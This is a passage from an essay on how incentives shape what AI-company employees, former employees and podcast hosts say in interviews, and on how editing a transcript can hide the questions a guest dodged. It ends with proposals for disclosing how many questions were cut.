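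People who leave an AI company can still have reasons to shade what they say. Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That seems reasonable, although shares could push someone either way. Someone who still holds them would lose money by damaging the company, while someone who has sold them can speak frankly without that risk. Talking Points Memo also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions in three years, and these wouldn't disappear when he left.

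Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% while staying at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. The day after Coxon's announcement, he wrote that Coxon was right. He also wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's case shows that someone can speak frankly about extinction while working at an AI company. But a high estimate of the risk isn't embarrassing for Anthropic, since Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down. Admitting that there was no plan was probably harder, because producing one is close to Hubinger's own job. He softened the admission by adding that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best".

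Coxon and Hubinger agreed that the danger was real, but one left and the other stayed. This suggests that employment distorts what people say about their company more than what they say about AI. A host could reasonably rely on current employees for probabilities and on former ones to learn how a company makes its decisions. The host should also ask former employees, "When did you first think this, and whom did you tell?" An answer with dates and names can show whether they changed their minds or became free to speak, and former colleagues can check it.

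### What hosts owe their guests

Hosts have ties of their own. Patel often meets Douglas, Bricken and the other friends who feed him ideas, and Bricken told him in the AMA episode that he, Bricken, also benefits enormously from hearing what everyone else has to say. So when a guest from this circle agrees with Patel, the two may have picked up the same opinion from the group rather than reached it independently.

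Friendship can also make a host more direct. Patel told Bricken that he was evading the question about taxes, which is easier to say to a friend than to a stranger. The experiments on good listening suggest that people admit to more mixed feelings when they feel at ease. But a friend may be less willing to ask something that could hurt the guest at work, such as whether their employer should stop training a model. A host with close friends at a company could leave those questions to a co-host without friends there.

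Hosts also depend on access to guests, and the head of an AI company can choose among many hosts and avoid the difficult ones. Patel has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with such people. He said he first saw the podcast as a viable business when he was selling advertisements for an interview with Mark Zuckerberg. His book *The Scaling Era* consists of excerpts from his interviews, many of them with people who run or work at AI companies.

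Patel responds that famous guests hardly matter to the show. His most popular guest by far is the historian Sarah Paine, who was little known to the public, followed by the geneticist David Reich. Both rank ahead of Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. This makes it easier for him to risk offending a chief executive. It doesn't help a host who wants to find out what the head of a particular company believes, because only that person can tell them.

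The interview with Jensen Huang shows that Patel will risk losing a guest's goodwill. Pirate Wires (2026) called the conversation cordial until they came to China, and the argument built up to Huang telling Patel, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser." The line became a popular meme. Attention like that may be worth more to a podcast than a chief executive's goodwill, so a host may be tempted to press on whatever makes the guest angry instead of the reasons for the guest's view.

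Financial ties are easier to deal with than friendships. A host who owns shares in a guest's company could lose money if the guest gives a damaging answer, but the host can disclose the shares at the start of the episode, sell them, or let someone else do the interview. A host can't give up a friendship as easily as shares, and listeners can't easily tell how much it has affected the questions.

### What an edited transcript leaves out

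80,000 Hours lets guests cut whatever they like, and Tetlock's experiment gives a reason to think this helps. Guests who can remove a remark later haven't committed to it, so they have less reason to defend it and more freedom to think aloud. But if guests and producers cut the answers that went badly, readers can't tell from the transcript how often a guest dodged questions.

Suppose a host asks 100 questions and the guest dodges 30 of them. A producer cuts 20 of the dodges because they are dull, and 10 answers to save time. The published transcript contains 70 questions, 10 of them dodged, so the guest appears to have dodged 14% of the questions instead of 30%. A guest who dodged 10 of 70 questions in an uncut interview would look the same. The published rate will be too low whenever the producer cuts a larger share of the dodges than of the answers.

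If the show announced that it had cut 30 questions, readers could at least work out how many of the 100 questions the guest might have dodged. The number could be anywhere from 10, if the guest properly answered every cut question, to 40, if the guest dodged them all. That's a wide range, but readers would know not to take the 14% seriously.

Cuts can also make a host look worse. Wiblin seems to have let Shah's concession about deception pass, but he may have asked an unproductive follow-up that was later cut. Claims about what a host failed to ask are therefore safest when limited to the published episode.

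Producers may also change the order of a conversation. One of the two students who interviewed Wiblin and Harris for the 80,000 Hours episode about the show could stay for only about the first hour. In the finished episode she disappears, comes back and disappears again, because the producers moved sections around. Few listeners would have noticed the reordering otherwise. The order matters to anyone who wants to know whether a guest raised a doubt before taking a position or only after the host attacked that position.

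An edited transcript is much better evidence of what a guest did say than of what the guest didn't say. A researcher who reads through a concession and leaves it in, despite having the right to delete it, has in effect confirmed it. Dodges left in the transcript are informative for the same reason. Nanda, for instance, was apparently content for the public to hear him decline to discuss slowing AI down.

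Raw recordings would let someone count the dodges, measure the pauses and see how many times the host had to ask. The most valuable parts would be the answers guests chose to record again, because they show what the same person said before and after having time to think about how the first answer would sound in public. If a researcher only corrected the grammar, the audience had little effect on the published answer. If "about 30%" became "a risk we take seriously", a listener would know that the guest had removed a numerical estimate because of the audience.

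Publishing these recordings would break the promise that encourages guests to talk freely, and few would agree to it after the 2020 leak. Producers could instead let an outside researcher listen in confidence and publish only the totals. Even a note at the top of each transcript would help if it gave the number of questions cut by the producer and the number cut at the guest's request. The distinction matters because producers mostly cut boring material, while guests who ask for cuts usually have something to lose.
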